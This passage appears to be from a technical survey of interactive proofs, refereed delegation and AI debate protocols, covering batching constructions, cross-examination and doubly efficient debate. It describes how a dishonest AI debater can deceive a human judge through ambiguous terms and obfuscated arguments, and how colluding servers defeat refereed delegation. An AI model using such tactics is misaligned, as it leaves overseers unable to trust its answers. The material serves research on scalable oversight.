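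Their version follows from a more general theorem in the 2016 paper. For arbitrary T, the verifier's time is n·polylog(T) + T^O(δ)·poly(S) and the prover's is T^(1+O(δ))·poly(S). Here δ may shrink as the input grows, but 1/δ may not exceed a small fixed power of log T. A larger T requires a smaller δ to keep T^O(δ) polynomial in n, but the bound on 1/δ limits how small δ can be. So T can be at most n^((log n)^c) for a small constant c, which is slightly more than polynomial.

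### Many segments for little more than the price of one

The construction starts by cutting the computation into pieces. For a run of a million steps, for example, the prover sends the machine's configuration after every thousandth step. This splits the original claim into 1,000 claims of the form "from this configuration, the machine reaches that one in 1,000 steps". The honest prover already produced these configurations when it ran the program, so it only has to copy them out.

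The verifier now has 1,000 claims to check. Checking them one at a time takes as long as checking the whole run. Checking ten at random is cheap but nearly useless, because a cheater can follow the true computation for most of the run, jump within one segment to a configuration that leads to the result it wants, and continue correctly from there. Only one claim in 1,000 is then false, and ten random checks find it with a probability of 1 per cent. (A second, competing prover could simply point to the false segment, and a debate protocol of 2023 handles the same computations in this way.)

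The verifier therefore needs batching, a way to check k claims together with much less than k times the work of checking one, while still catching even a single false claim. Goldreich observes that the protocol for IP = PSPACE already does this. The verifier's work in that protocol depends on how much memory the computation uses, and running k computations one after another takes only about log k more bits of memory than running one. But the honest prover needs exponential time.

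Batching with an efficient prover is easiest to explain for claims that each have exactly one valid written proof. To batch k such claims, the prover writes their encoded proofs as the rows of a table. The encoding is of the kind Babai and colleagues introduced in 1991, which lets a verifier check a proof by reading a few of its bits. The prover first sends each column's parity, a bit that records whether the column contains an odd number of ones. The verifier then picks a few random columns, the prover reveals them, and the verifier checks the revealed bits of each row and the parity of each revealed column.

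If a cheater falsifies only one row, the parities and the correct rows determine the false row before the verifier chooses its columns, and the check on that row exposes it. A cheater can escape by falsifying two rows with the same invented bits, which cancel in every parity. Longer checksums, of about d·log k bits per column, prevent this for up to d false rows. To get past them, a cheater has to falsify more than d rows, and the verifier can then request about k/d complete rows at random and will probably find a false one. With 10,000 claims and d = 100, the checksums and the random rows are each about as long as 100 proofs, leaving out logarithmic factors, while the simple method needs 10,000 proofs. Batching the sampled rows in the same way reduces the communication further.

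The verifier may catch the cheater on a row whose claim is true. To make its checksums come out right, the cheater has to give wrong proofs for true claims, and the verifier can recognise them because each true claim has only one right proof. If a claim had several valid proofs, the cheater could switch between them without being detected. Reingold and colleagues left open whether batching works for all of NP. Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*, cite later evidence that it does not. A problem in NP that allowed such efficient batching would also have proofs that hide which of several solutions the prover holds, even from a verifier with unlimited computing power, and it seems unlikely that every problem in NP has such proofs.

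A segment of a long computation is usually still too long to have a short written proof, so the verifier has to check it interactively. The 2016 paper therefore defines an unambiguous interactive proof, in which the verifier will probably reject if the prover ever departs from the prescribed answer, even when the original claim is true. Sum-check has this property. In the example with the true sum 6, a prover could send 4X + 1 instead of 2X + 2 and pass the first check, since 1 + 5 is also 6, but it would then almost certainly have to defend a false claim. The layer-by-layer protocol of 2008 is unambiguous for the same reason.

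To batch k such proofs, the verifier runs them side by side and sends the same random message to all k in each round. The k answers form the rows of a table, and the prover sends only the table's checksums. Batching k copies of a protocol for t-step computations gives a protocol for computations of k·t steps, which can be batched again to handle longer ones. Each batching step makes the verifier read more of the conversation, so Reingold and colleagues follow it with another transformation that reduces how much the verifier reads. By Goldreich's count, the full proof takes 70 pages.

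### How far each protocol reaches

The 2016 record stood for almost ten years. The table gives the longest running times for which a verifier running in time polynomial in n can check a computation that uses polynomial memory. To show the growth, the third column gives the power of n for an input of 2^20 (about a million) bits, ignoring hidden constants. The 2016 value assumes c = 0.1, since the papers describe c only as small.

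| Protocol | Longest running time T | Power of n at n = 2^20 | Honest prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reingold and colleagues, 2016 | n^((log n)^c) | 1.3 | T^(1+O(δ))·poly(S) |
| Berger and colleagues, 2025 | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) | 2.2 | T·poly(n) |
| Chen and colleagues, June 2026 | n^O(log n) | 20 | poly(S, T) |

Berger and colleagues kept the overall plan of the 2016 version but reduced the communication needed for batching. Suppose the base protocol has ℓ rounds and messages of length a bits. With their method, batching k copies multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log k. It also multiplies the message length by ℓ times a power of log k and adds a term polynomial in ℓ. The 2016 version's total communication was at least (poly(a)·k^ε + k)·ℓ^(1/ε), for a constant ε chosen by the designer.

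The 2025 record follows from these figures. The prover has to list the intermediate configurations, so a polynomial-time verifier can cut a computation into at most polynomially many segments at once. If it uses n segments at each level, r levels reach T = n^r. Each level multiplies the number of rounds by some power of log n, and the length of the messages by the number of rounds accumulated so far. After r levels, the messages have grown by a factor of log n raised to a power proportional to r², which stays polynomial in n as long as r² is at most about log n / log log n.

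Chen and colleagues, who include two of the 2025 authors, batch the computations directly instead of batching interactive proofs. Batching needs uniqueness, which these computations already have because a deterministic machine passes through exactly one sequence of configurations from a given start. Their general theorem gives a proof for any computation with time T and memory S, and the verifier runs in time polynomial in S and 2^√(log T).

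For a computation of 2^100 steps, log T is 100 and the second quantity is 2^10, or about 1,000. For 2^400 steps, it is 2^20, or about a million. These step counts equal n^(log n) for inputs of n = 2^10 and n = 2^20 bits, so in both cases the second quantity equals n. This is why the verifier's time stays polynomial in n up to T = n^O(log n). A computation of 2^100 steps is too long to run, but for 2^36 steps, or about 69 billion, the quantity is only 64.

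For computations of realistic length, the memory S adds more to the verifier's time than the number of steps T does. The verifier's time is at most 2^O(√(log T))·S², apart from factors for the desired error probability and the logarithm of S. For a computation of 2^40 steps, S² exceeds T once the program uses more than 2^20 bits, or 128 kilobytes. The verifier then saves no time compared with running the program itself, so "limited memory" is a strict condition.

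### The four steps of the 2026 protocol

The protocol needs an interactive proof of proximity, which Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson introduced in 2013 for verifiers that read only a few places in a very long input. Such a verifier would overlook a single wrong symbol, so the proof guarantees rejection only if more than d places would have to change to make the input correct. This weaker guarantee lets the verifier read only about a fraction 1/d of the input. Berger and colleagues adapted the tool to tables, where the verifier reads a few complete rows and the required changes are counted in rows.

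The 2026 protocol checks k claims at once, each of which states that the machine gets from one configuration to another in T steps. Two parameters control it, the number of segments λ into which it cuts each computation and the distance d. The authors set them equal in their outline. With 1,000 claims and λ = d = 10, the honest prover forms a table with 1,000 rows. Each row contains a claim's starting configuration, the nine configurations that divide the run into ten equal parts, and the final configuration. The verifier never sees the whole table. The protocol then goes through four steps:

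1. The prover sends checksums of every column, long enough that any two different tables with the same checksums differ in at least 2d + 1 rows, here 21.
2. The two parties run the whole protocol on the 10,000 shorter claims in the table, each a tenth as long. The verifier does not look at these claims. It comes away with a simple test that they should pass, and that they will almost certainly fail if one of them is false.
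3. The two parties run an interactive proof of proximity for the statement that the table fits the checksums and passes the test. It leaves the verifier with roughly k/d of the rows, here about 100, and a new test for those rows alone.
4. The two parties run the whole protocol on the 100 or so original claims that belong to those rows, and check at the same time that the intermediate configurations of these runs pass the new test.

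The second step makes the computations shorter but more numerous, and the fourth reduces their number. Repeating these two steps eventually produces claims that are easy to check. When the computations are only a few steps long, a shallow circuit can check them all together, and the 2008 protocol handles that circuit. When only a few claims are left, the prover sends the intermediate configurations themselves, without checksums.

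To see why a cheating prover fails, suppose that at least one of the 1,000 claims is false. We can compare whatever the prover does with the true table, which contains the intermediate configurations that the machine really reaches from each starting configuration. This table exists and is unique even for false claims, because the machine is deterministic. The prover's checksums leave two possibilities.

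Either every table that fits the checksums differs from the true one in more than ten rows, or at least one differs in ten rows or fewer. In the first case, the true table is far from satisfying the statement in the third step, and the verifier can detect this with the proof of proximity.

In the latter case, only one such table can exist, because two such tables would differ from each other in at most 20 rows, and the checksums rule that out. The prover has therefore committed itself to that table, although it sent only checksums. The table contains the start and end of the false claim, and a chain of ten true segments cannot connect them, so at least one of its 10,000 shorter claims is false. The second step then produces a test that this table fails. No table within ten rows of the true one now both fits the checksums and passes the test, so the true table is again far from satisfying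 the statement.

In both cases, the verifier has a test after the third step that the true contents of its 100 or so rows fail with high probability. The fourth step checks the true contents against this test. Chen and colleagues call this a win-win argument. A cheater either departs from the true table in many rows, which sampling detects, or commits to a table with a false segment.

The verifier's work depends on how often the protocol calls itself. Each call makes two more, one on shorter claims and one on fewer claims. If a computation takes T = λ^ρ steps, a path through the tree of calls contains ρ shortenings and at most ρ reductions, and never reduces the number of claims below one. The number of such paths is the ρth Catalan number, which is roughly 4^ρ. Cutting each run into more segments reduces the number of levels but adds configurations to checksum in every call. The two effects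 balance when λ is about 2^√(log T), which makes ρ equal to √(log T). For 2^100 steps, λ is 1,024 and ρ is 10, and the tenth Catalan number is 16,796.

### What is still missing

A doubly efficient version of IP = PSPACE would cover every running time possible in polynomial memory, but no known protocol is efficient for both parties in the middle of that range. By Reingold and colleagues' account, the 2008 protocol has a prover that runs in time poly(n)·2^S, which is polynomial in T when the computation takes about 2^S steps. For a program with 2^20 bits of memory and an input of the same length, again ignoring constants, the 2026 protocol covers running times up to about 2^400 steps, and the 2008 protocol covers those from about 2^1,000,000 steps.

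Chen and colleagues argue that it will be hard to close this gap with the method of 2016 and 2025. Those papers use batching as a black box: they take any unambiguous proof, batch it, and use the result as the starting point for the next level. Even if a batch of k proofs took only twice the resources of one proof, the resources needed would double at every level. They would stay polynomial in n for about log n levels, and with polynomially many segments per level this again gives T = n^O(log n). To go further, a batch would have to take only 1 + o(1) times the resources of a single proof, where o(1) shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues call this a "rate-1" batch proof and think it would be hard to construct.

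Their own protocol currently handles computations only up to the same running time, because the number of calls grows about fourfold with every level. They expect the direct approach to be easier to improve, but don't show how. The barrier applies to one method of construction, and they do not claim that doubly efficient proofs for longer computations are impossible.

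## Competing provers and the first AI debate proposals, 1997–2020

Every protocol described so far has a single prover, and the verifier spends much of its effort checking whether that prover is lying. A second prover who wins by exposing lies can take over that work, but the verifier must then assume that at least one prover is honest.

### Refereed games

Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, trace the competing-prover model, called the refereed game, to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz. One prover argues that the answer to a question is yes, and the other argues that it is no. The verifier exchanges private messages with each prover and then decides which is right. The prover with the correct answer follows the protocol, and the other may do anything.

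In 1997 Feige and Kilian worked out how much a verifier can learn from competing provers with unlimited computing power. With one round of questions and answers, these refereed games solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and with polynomially many rounds they solve exactly those in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, Feige and Kilian built the longer games with the algebraic technique of Lund and colleagues, and Koller and Megiddo proved that no such game can go beyond EXP. A single prover never gets beyond PSPACE, and the known protocols need many rounds to reach it. Reaching EXP depends on secrecy, since games in which both provers see everything the verifier does are limited to PSPACE.

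Kol and Raz combined these games with the layer-by-layer protocol of 2008 and obtained honest provers that run in time polynomial in the circuit's size. For a circuit of depth D and any number of rounds r, their protocol exchanges D^(1/r)·polylog(size) bits. If the circuit has a short description, the verifier's running time has the same form, plus nearly linear time to encode the input. At depth 2^20, about a million, D^(1/r) is a million with one round but only 16 with five. With slightly more rounds, depth has almost no effect on these bounds, whereas the single-prover protocol must go through every layer. The protocol is still sound against a cheater with unlimited computing power, as long as the other prover is honest.

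### Two servers that disagree

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum found a simpler method that works on ordinary programs. They presented it in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), with a prototype for Windows programs, and developed it further in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

Suppose a client sends a program of 2^20 steps to two servers and gets back two different results. Both servers started from the same state, so their states must first differ after some step. The client asks each server for a hash, a short fingerprint, of the machine's complete state after step 524,288. If the hashes match, the servers diverge in the second half of the run; otherwise, they diverge in the first. The client then asks about the middle of that half. After 20 such questions, it has found a single step where the servers agree on the state before the step but disagree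 on the state after it. The client carries out this step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong.

The client never needs to see the whole state. If the servers compute their fingerprints as a tree of hashes, a server can reveal the few memory entries that the disputed step uses and prove that they match the fingerprint it already sent. A cheater could forge this proof only by finding two states with the same fingerprint, so the protocol has computational soundness.

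The honest server runs the program, computes some hashes and may repeat parts of the run to answer the client's questions. The protocol is doubly efficient and works for every efficiently computable function, not only for shallow circuits or computations in limited memory. Its guarantee depends on the hash function and on at least one server being honest, whereas majority voting needs most servers to be honest.

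*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when that assumption fails. If all the servers lie, the protocol exposes every liar except one and then accepts the last one's result. Two servers that return the same false result never start a dispute.

*Verde* adapts the method to training and running neural networks. Hashing the state of a model with 8 billion weights takes about 15 seconds, too long to repeat after every training step, so each server saves only a limited number of checkpoints. If the servers' results differ, the client compares the checkpoints' hashes, and the servers rerun the first stretch on which they disagree, saving checkpoints more often. With 20 checkpoints per level, each server repeats less than 6 per cent of the training. Once they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step, the servers compare hashes for each operation within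 it, and the client recomputes one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Because of rounding, honest servers with different hardware can get different results. Arun and colleagues prevent this by fixing the order of the additions, which makes a one-billion-weight Llama model take about 60 per cent longer to run. Since two servers do the same work, the total computation is a little over three times that of an ordinary run. Arun and colleagues put the figure for cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more. Solberg's 2026 figure for proofs of inference is much lower, at 41 to 50 times, but still higher than the figure for competing servers.

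Both methods check only that a server ran a given program correctly. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends refereed delegation to judging the quality of a model. A learner questions two competing provers about models it can't inspect. If one prover is honest, the learner can assess the models more accurately than it could alone, using far fewer resources. The provers may have more computing power than the learner, know more about the models or have access to the correct answers.

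### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using competition to train AI systems on questions for which there is no program to rerun. Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers, but this fails when the answers are too hard for people to judge. In the proposed zero-sum game, two AI debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

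The system learns by playing against itself, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Once trained, it can answer questions without holding a debate. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their first example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Both debaters already know all the arguments, so each reply addresses the point on which the outcome depends, and the judge hears nothing about beaches or average temperatures.

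To find out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, this judge can answer questions in P. If a single system can show it a solution to check, it can also answer questions in NP. With two debaters who make one statement each, it can decide whether Alice has a statement that no reply by Bob defeats, and each further statement adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy. With polynomially many statements, optimal play lets the judge answer any question in PSPACE, because every PSPACE problem can be written as a game of polynomial length whose final position can be scored in polynomial time.

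By the theorem IP = PSPACE, an interactive proof with a single prover can also decide every problem in PSPACE, but only by turning the whole computation into polynomials, which nobody can do with human judgement. Debate needs only the judge's final verdict, however the judge reaches it.

Irving and colleagues allow their ML models "arbitrary computational power". They describe their complexity results as analogies and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

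### One path through a tree of claims

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong. Bob chooses the count he disputes, and Alice splits that again.

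| Range | Alice's claim | True count | Her claims for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 9 is prime. The judge, who has checked four small additions, sees that 9 is 3 times 3, so Bob wins. If Alice had started with six and split it correctly, Bob could have disputed only true claims, and she would have won.

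The complete tree of claims has 31 nodes, and the debate follows one path through it. Each doubling of the range adds one round. For the primes up to 2^200, the tree has more than 10^60 nodes, but the debate takes only 200 rounds. The judge can trust this path because if another had contained a clearer error, Bob would have chosen it.

But Bob can choose the right half only if he knows the true counts. Irving and colleagues note that the best known algorithm for counting the primes up to 2^n takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10^30 for n = 200. The judge's part of this debate is easy, but no real debater could do the computation the honest side requires. If Bob guessed instead, he would probably choose a half in which Alice's claim was true, and she could defend it honestly from then on.

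The 2018 paper contains one experiment, on pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program identified the digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six randomly chosen bright pixels. When two debaters who could see the whole picture committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent if the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. Because the honest debater was told the right digit, the experiment tested how well a debater could guide the judge, but not how much computation it takes to find the right answer.

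Most of the worries in the paper also concern the judge. People may stick to what they already believed, or fail to follow an argument of a hundred steps even if they can check each one. But the paper also raises the possibility that playing the game might take more capacity than knowing the answer, which would make debaters trained this way weaker than other AI systems.

### Cross-examination

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The questions, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020), came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics, and one of them had to defend a wrong answer. The judges did not know the physics and had at most ten minutes. The team wanted the judges to be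 right more than 90 per cent of the time.

In free discussion the dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject. The team therefore made both sides break their arguments into short claims and continue the debate on one disputed claim, much as in the prime-counting game. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous terms. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, making water spill over the edge of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. Water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't. The debater could use whichever meaning of "the iceberg" suited the claim under attack.

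Barnes and colleagues countered this with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which knows nothing about the debate after that point, and quote its answers to the judge. A copy asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air doesn't know which half of the argument is being challenged. If the copies all give the same answer, the dishonest debater must keep to one meaning and defend a false claim. If they give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Saving copies is easy with AI systems. For people, they suggested bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

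By their account, cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. In the 2018 game, debaters can settle a computation of 2^100 steps by repeated halving, but only if they can write down the machine's state at each midpoint for the judge, which they can't do if the machine uses 2^100 bits of memory. A dishonest debater can then describe the midpoint vaguely and reinterpret the description later, as with the iceberg.

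With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater for single bits, such as the 5,000th bit of memory after step 7,000,000. The copies cannot adapt their answers to the course of the debate, so unless they contradict each other, the dishonest debater has in effect committed itself to a complete record of the computation, with 2^200 entries. A record that leads to a false result must contain an entry that doesn't follow from the few entries that should determine it. The honest debater quotes these entries, and the judge checks that one step.

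This covers computations that take exponential time. NEXP also includes problems whose positive answers have exponentially long proofs, which take exponential time to check. A debater who claims that such a proof exists can be asked for its bits in the same way, and the record then shows the checking of the proof. (Babai, Fortnow and Lund had reached the same class around 1990 by questioning cooperating provers separately.)

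The honest debater now has to know how the copies would answer all 2^200 possible questions and find the wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues listed the limits of real debaters among their concerns. They also suspected that the game has no stable solution, because a dishonest debater does best with answers that its own copies can predict but its opponent cannot.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes ran into this difficulty in practice while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She was sure that, without friction, both jets would reach equally far, because any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. In the dishonest role, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. In the honest role, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

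In their December 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the general problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument with so many steps, and so few flawed ones, that neither debater knows where the flaw is. Both know that the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If the judge picks a step to check, it will almost certainly be correct.

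Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, though nobody has published the factors. The honest debater argues that it is not prime because it fails a standard primality test that has been proven to work. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. For the example to work as intended, we can restrict it to the smaller factor, since the larger must be above the number's square root. The honest debater knows that the smaller factor is on one side of X, but not which side. A debater who could always tell could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, and so solve a problem that much of cryptography relies on being hard. A debater who has to guess would need to be right about a thousand times in a row to find it.

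Barnes and Christiano do not think that this example would defeat debate. A judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about primality, so that a failure to find a flaw counts for much less on the dishonest side. Their example from formal logic has no such giveaway. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks an unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can check, for example that the 10^30th binary digit of pi is 1. It then makes two claims:

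1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Exactly one of them is false, but finding out which means finding out whether A is true. The dishonest debater supports each claim with two more, using two further unknown statements, B and C:

- Claim 1 follows from "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A".
- Claim 2 follows from "if C, then claim 2" and "if (if C, then claim 2), then claim 2".

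Whatever the truth about A, B and C, exactly one of the four new claims is false.

| A | Deciding statement | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | if B, then A |
| false | B is false | if (if B, then A), then A |
| true | C is true | if C, then claim 2 |
| true | C is false | if (if C, then claim 2), then claim 2 |

Each further round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and a judge who checks 1,000 at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which claim is false.

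The same method works in ordinary language. The debater picks a relevant-sounding claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to support any conclusion. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because they made the arguments themselves and published no systematic test of whether other physicists could find the flaws.

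A judge who refused to trust long arguments would also reject many honest ones, because honest arguments are often long. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments as trees, which already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' confidence in a claim differed at most between near certainty and 96 per cent, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater facing such an argument can say that it contains a mistake somewhere, which is also what an honest debater says about an obfuscated argument. Obfuscated arguments therefore win if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, but long honest arguments lose if the judge gives way to unspecific doubts.

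### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE and NEXP results do not solve this problem, because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Such a debater would compute the digit of pi or factor RSA-2048 and identify the false claim, so no argument would be obfuscated for it. The proofs show that a winning reply exists, as it does in every example above, but they do not show how much computation it takes to find one.

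Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA, named after Merlin and Arthur, contains the problems whose positive answers have written proofs of polynomial length that a verifier can check using coin tosses. Debate is hardly necessary for such problems, because each side can write out its whole argument and a model trained to imitate a human judge can go through all of it.

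They had hoped for more because an AI system may reach a correct answer by a short route that people can't follow. Similarly, a physicist may be right to be 90 per cent confident in an answer, thanks to concepts and instincts built up over years, without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, describes the problem in terms of length. An argument short enough for an AI system to check may be so much longer in a form people can judge that the system could never write it out. If the length were squared, for instance, a million steps would become a trillion. The debaters would have to explore the long version selectively, using the short one as a guide, and in an obfuscated argument they can end up in parts of the long version where the short one doesn't help.

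An honest server in refereed delegation never has this problem. Both servers run the same deterministic program, so the honest one has already computed every state the client might ask about and can always tell where its opponent went wrong. In a debate, the dishonest side chooses how to break up the question and can choose claims that the honest side has never had reason to work out, so the honest side's workload depends on its opponent. A better judge would not solve this, since the judge in these examples can already check any single step correctly. The 2023 protocols include a limit on the honest debater's work in their definition, as delegation theory did for provers in 2008, and prover–estimator debate (2025) addresses obfuscated arguments directly.

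## Debate with affordable honest debaters, 2023

In the debate games of 2018 and 2020, the honest side always has a winning strategy, but that strategy could take more computation than any real AI system can perform. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes a limit on the honest side's computation in its definition of a debate protocol and presents protocols that satisfy it.

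Their main example is a language model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and only human judgement can decide whether it is. Paying lawyers to read a whole contract for a single training label would be far too expensive. The three researchers, then at Google DeepMind, wanted debate rules under which a person reads only a few sentences, however long the contract is, and the honest debater does little more work than it takes to check the contract.

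### The definition

Suppose that the instructions for checking a contract form a program of T steps. Most steps apply a fixed rule to earlier results. The others put a yes-or-no question of up to l bits to the oracle, such as "Is this clause ambiguous?" For the judge, consulting the oracle means asking a real person. For the debaters it means predicting what that person would say, which counts as a single step, and they are free to lie about their predictions. Only the judge's questions count as human effort. (The protocols below assume that each question has one fixed answer; uncertain human answers need a different protocol.)

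Alice argues that the program's answer is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. A debate protocol prescribes an honest strategy for each of them and a procedure for the judge. Three quantities describe what it costs: the running time of the honest strategies, the judge's running time, and the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes and Alice follows her strategy, the judge accepts her claim with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
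- Soundness: if the answer is no and Bob follows his strategy, the judge accepts Alice's claim with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. In the protocols of this section c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest debater always wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a debate doubly efficient if the honest strategies run in time polynomial in n, and the judge runs in time at most linear in n and in l and asks few questions, ideally a constant number.

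The definition deliberately limits only the honest debater's running time and lets the dishonest one compute without limit. In a proof with a single prover, the honest prover's running time matters only when the claim is true, because the verifier catches false claims on its own. In a debate, Bob has to catch them, so the definition has to limit an honest Bob's running time as well as an honest Alice's. A protocol in which obfuscated arguments succeed does not meet the definition, because refuting them would take an honest Bob more time than it allows.

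In practice the two debaters would probably be copies of one model, with equal computing power. A guarantee against opponents with unlimited computing power is stronger than this case needs, but it means nobody has to predict which tricks a clever model might discover. It also turns the 2018 hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie into a provable statement.

### Halving the dispute

The simplest protocol resembles refereed delegation, except that Alice writes out whole configurations instead of hashes, and Bob, rather than the client, chooses which half of the run to examine next. Suppose the program takes T = 2^20 (1,048,576) steps and Alice falsely claims that it ends with the answer yes. After 20 rounds of halving, a single step remains.

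The table shows some of the rounds for an Alice who follows the true run at first, gets step 700,000 wrong, and continues from the false configuration.

| Round | Disputed part of the run | Alice's configuration in the middle | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | after 524,288 steps, correct | second half |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | after 786,432 steps, false | first half |
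| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | after 655,360 steps, correct | second half |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | after 720,896 steps, false | first half |
| 20 | 699,998 to 700,000 | after 699,999 steps, correct | second half |

The judge now has the configurations before and after step 700,000. If the step applies a rule, the judge applies the rule to the first configuration and sees that the result differs from the second. If the step consults the oracle, the judge asks a person that one question.

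Bob follows a simple rule. If Alice's middle configuration is false, he disputes the first half, and if it is correct, he disputes the second. The disputed part then always starts with a true configuration and ends with a false one, and this is still so when it has shrunk to one step. To apply the rule, Bob runs the program from the start of the disputed part to its middle and compares the result with what Alice wrote. This takes 524,288 steps in the first round, half as many in the second, and about a million in total, in addition to the run that told him the answer in the first place. (The protocol as printed continues with the half that Bob did not dispute, but the proof makes clear that it should be the other one.)

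If Alice is honest, all her configurations are correct. A dishonest Bob can send the debate into either half, but it will always end at a step that passes the judge's check.

For a program that runs for T steps with S bits of memory, the honest debaters need O(T log T) time, where O(·) leaves out constant factors. The log T factor comes from keeping track of a position in memory, which takes about log T bits, or 20 for a million steps. The judge needs O(S log T) time and asks at most one question. If the program runs for a million steps with 1,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20,000 bits to settle the debate.

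Like the single-prover protocols of 2016 to 2026, this protocol handles long computations that use limited memory, but it is much simpler. It needs no polynomials, checksums or random choices, and it still works when the program queries an oracle. The judge's work grows only in proportion to S, while the verifier's work in the 2016 single-prover protocol grows roughly in proportion to S². When Brown-Cohen and colleagues made this comparison, nobody knew whether a single-prover protocol could do as well. The judge gets these advantages by relying on an honest opponent, which a single-prover protocol lacks.

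Memory is still a limit, though a less severe one. If the program used 2^20 bits of memory, the judge would have to read about 21 million bits and would save no time over running the program. But the judge would ask a human only one question, while the program might ask hundreds of thousands.

### One wrong entry in a written transcript

The second protocol removes the dependence on memory. Alice writes out a transcript of the program, with one entry for each step. Bob names an entry that he says is wrong and the earlier entries it should follow from. The judge reads only these entries and checks whether the named one is right. If it is, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

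In this example, a program decides whether all three clauses of a contract are sound. Clause 2 is unsound. The last two columns show two ways Alice might try to defend the contract.

| Entry | Depends on | True value | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clause 1 is sound | human judgement | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Clause 2 is sound | human judgement | no | yes | no |
| 3. Clause 3 is sound | human judgement | yes | yes | yes |
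| 4. Clauses 1 and 2 are both sound | entries 1 and 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 5. All three clauses are sound | entries 3 and 4 | no | yes | yes |

In the first attempt, Alice lies about what a person would say about clause 2. Bob names entry 2, and the judge shows the clause to a person. Entries 4 and 5 are false too, but they follow correctly from the entries before them, so Bob would lose if he named either. In the second attempt, Alice admits that clause 2 is unsound and then draws the wrong conclusion. Bob names entry 4, and the judge can see the mistake without asking anyone.

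The honest side always wins. If Alice is honest, every entry in her transcript is correct, so she wins whichever one Bob names. If the true answer is no and Alice claims yes, her transcript ends differently from the true one, so there is a first entry where the two differ. The entries before it are correct and determine what it should be, so it fails the judge's test. Bob finds it by running the program and comparing his results with Alice's transcript from the beginning.

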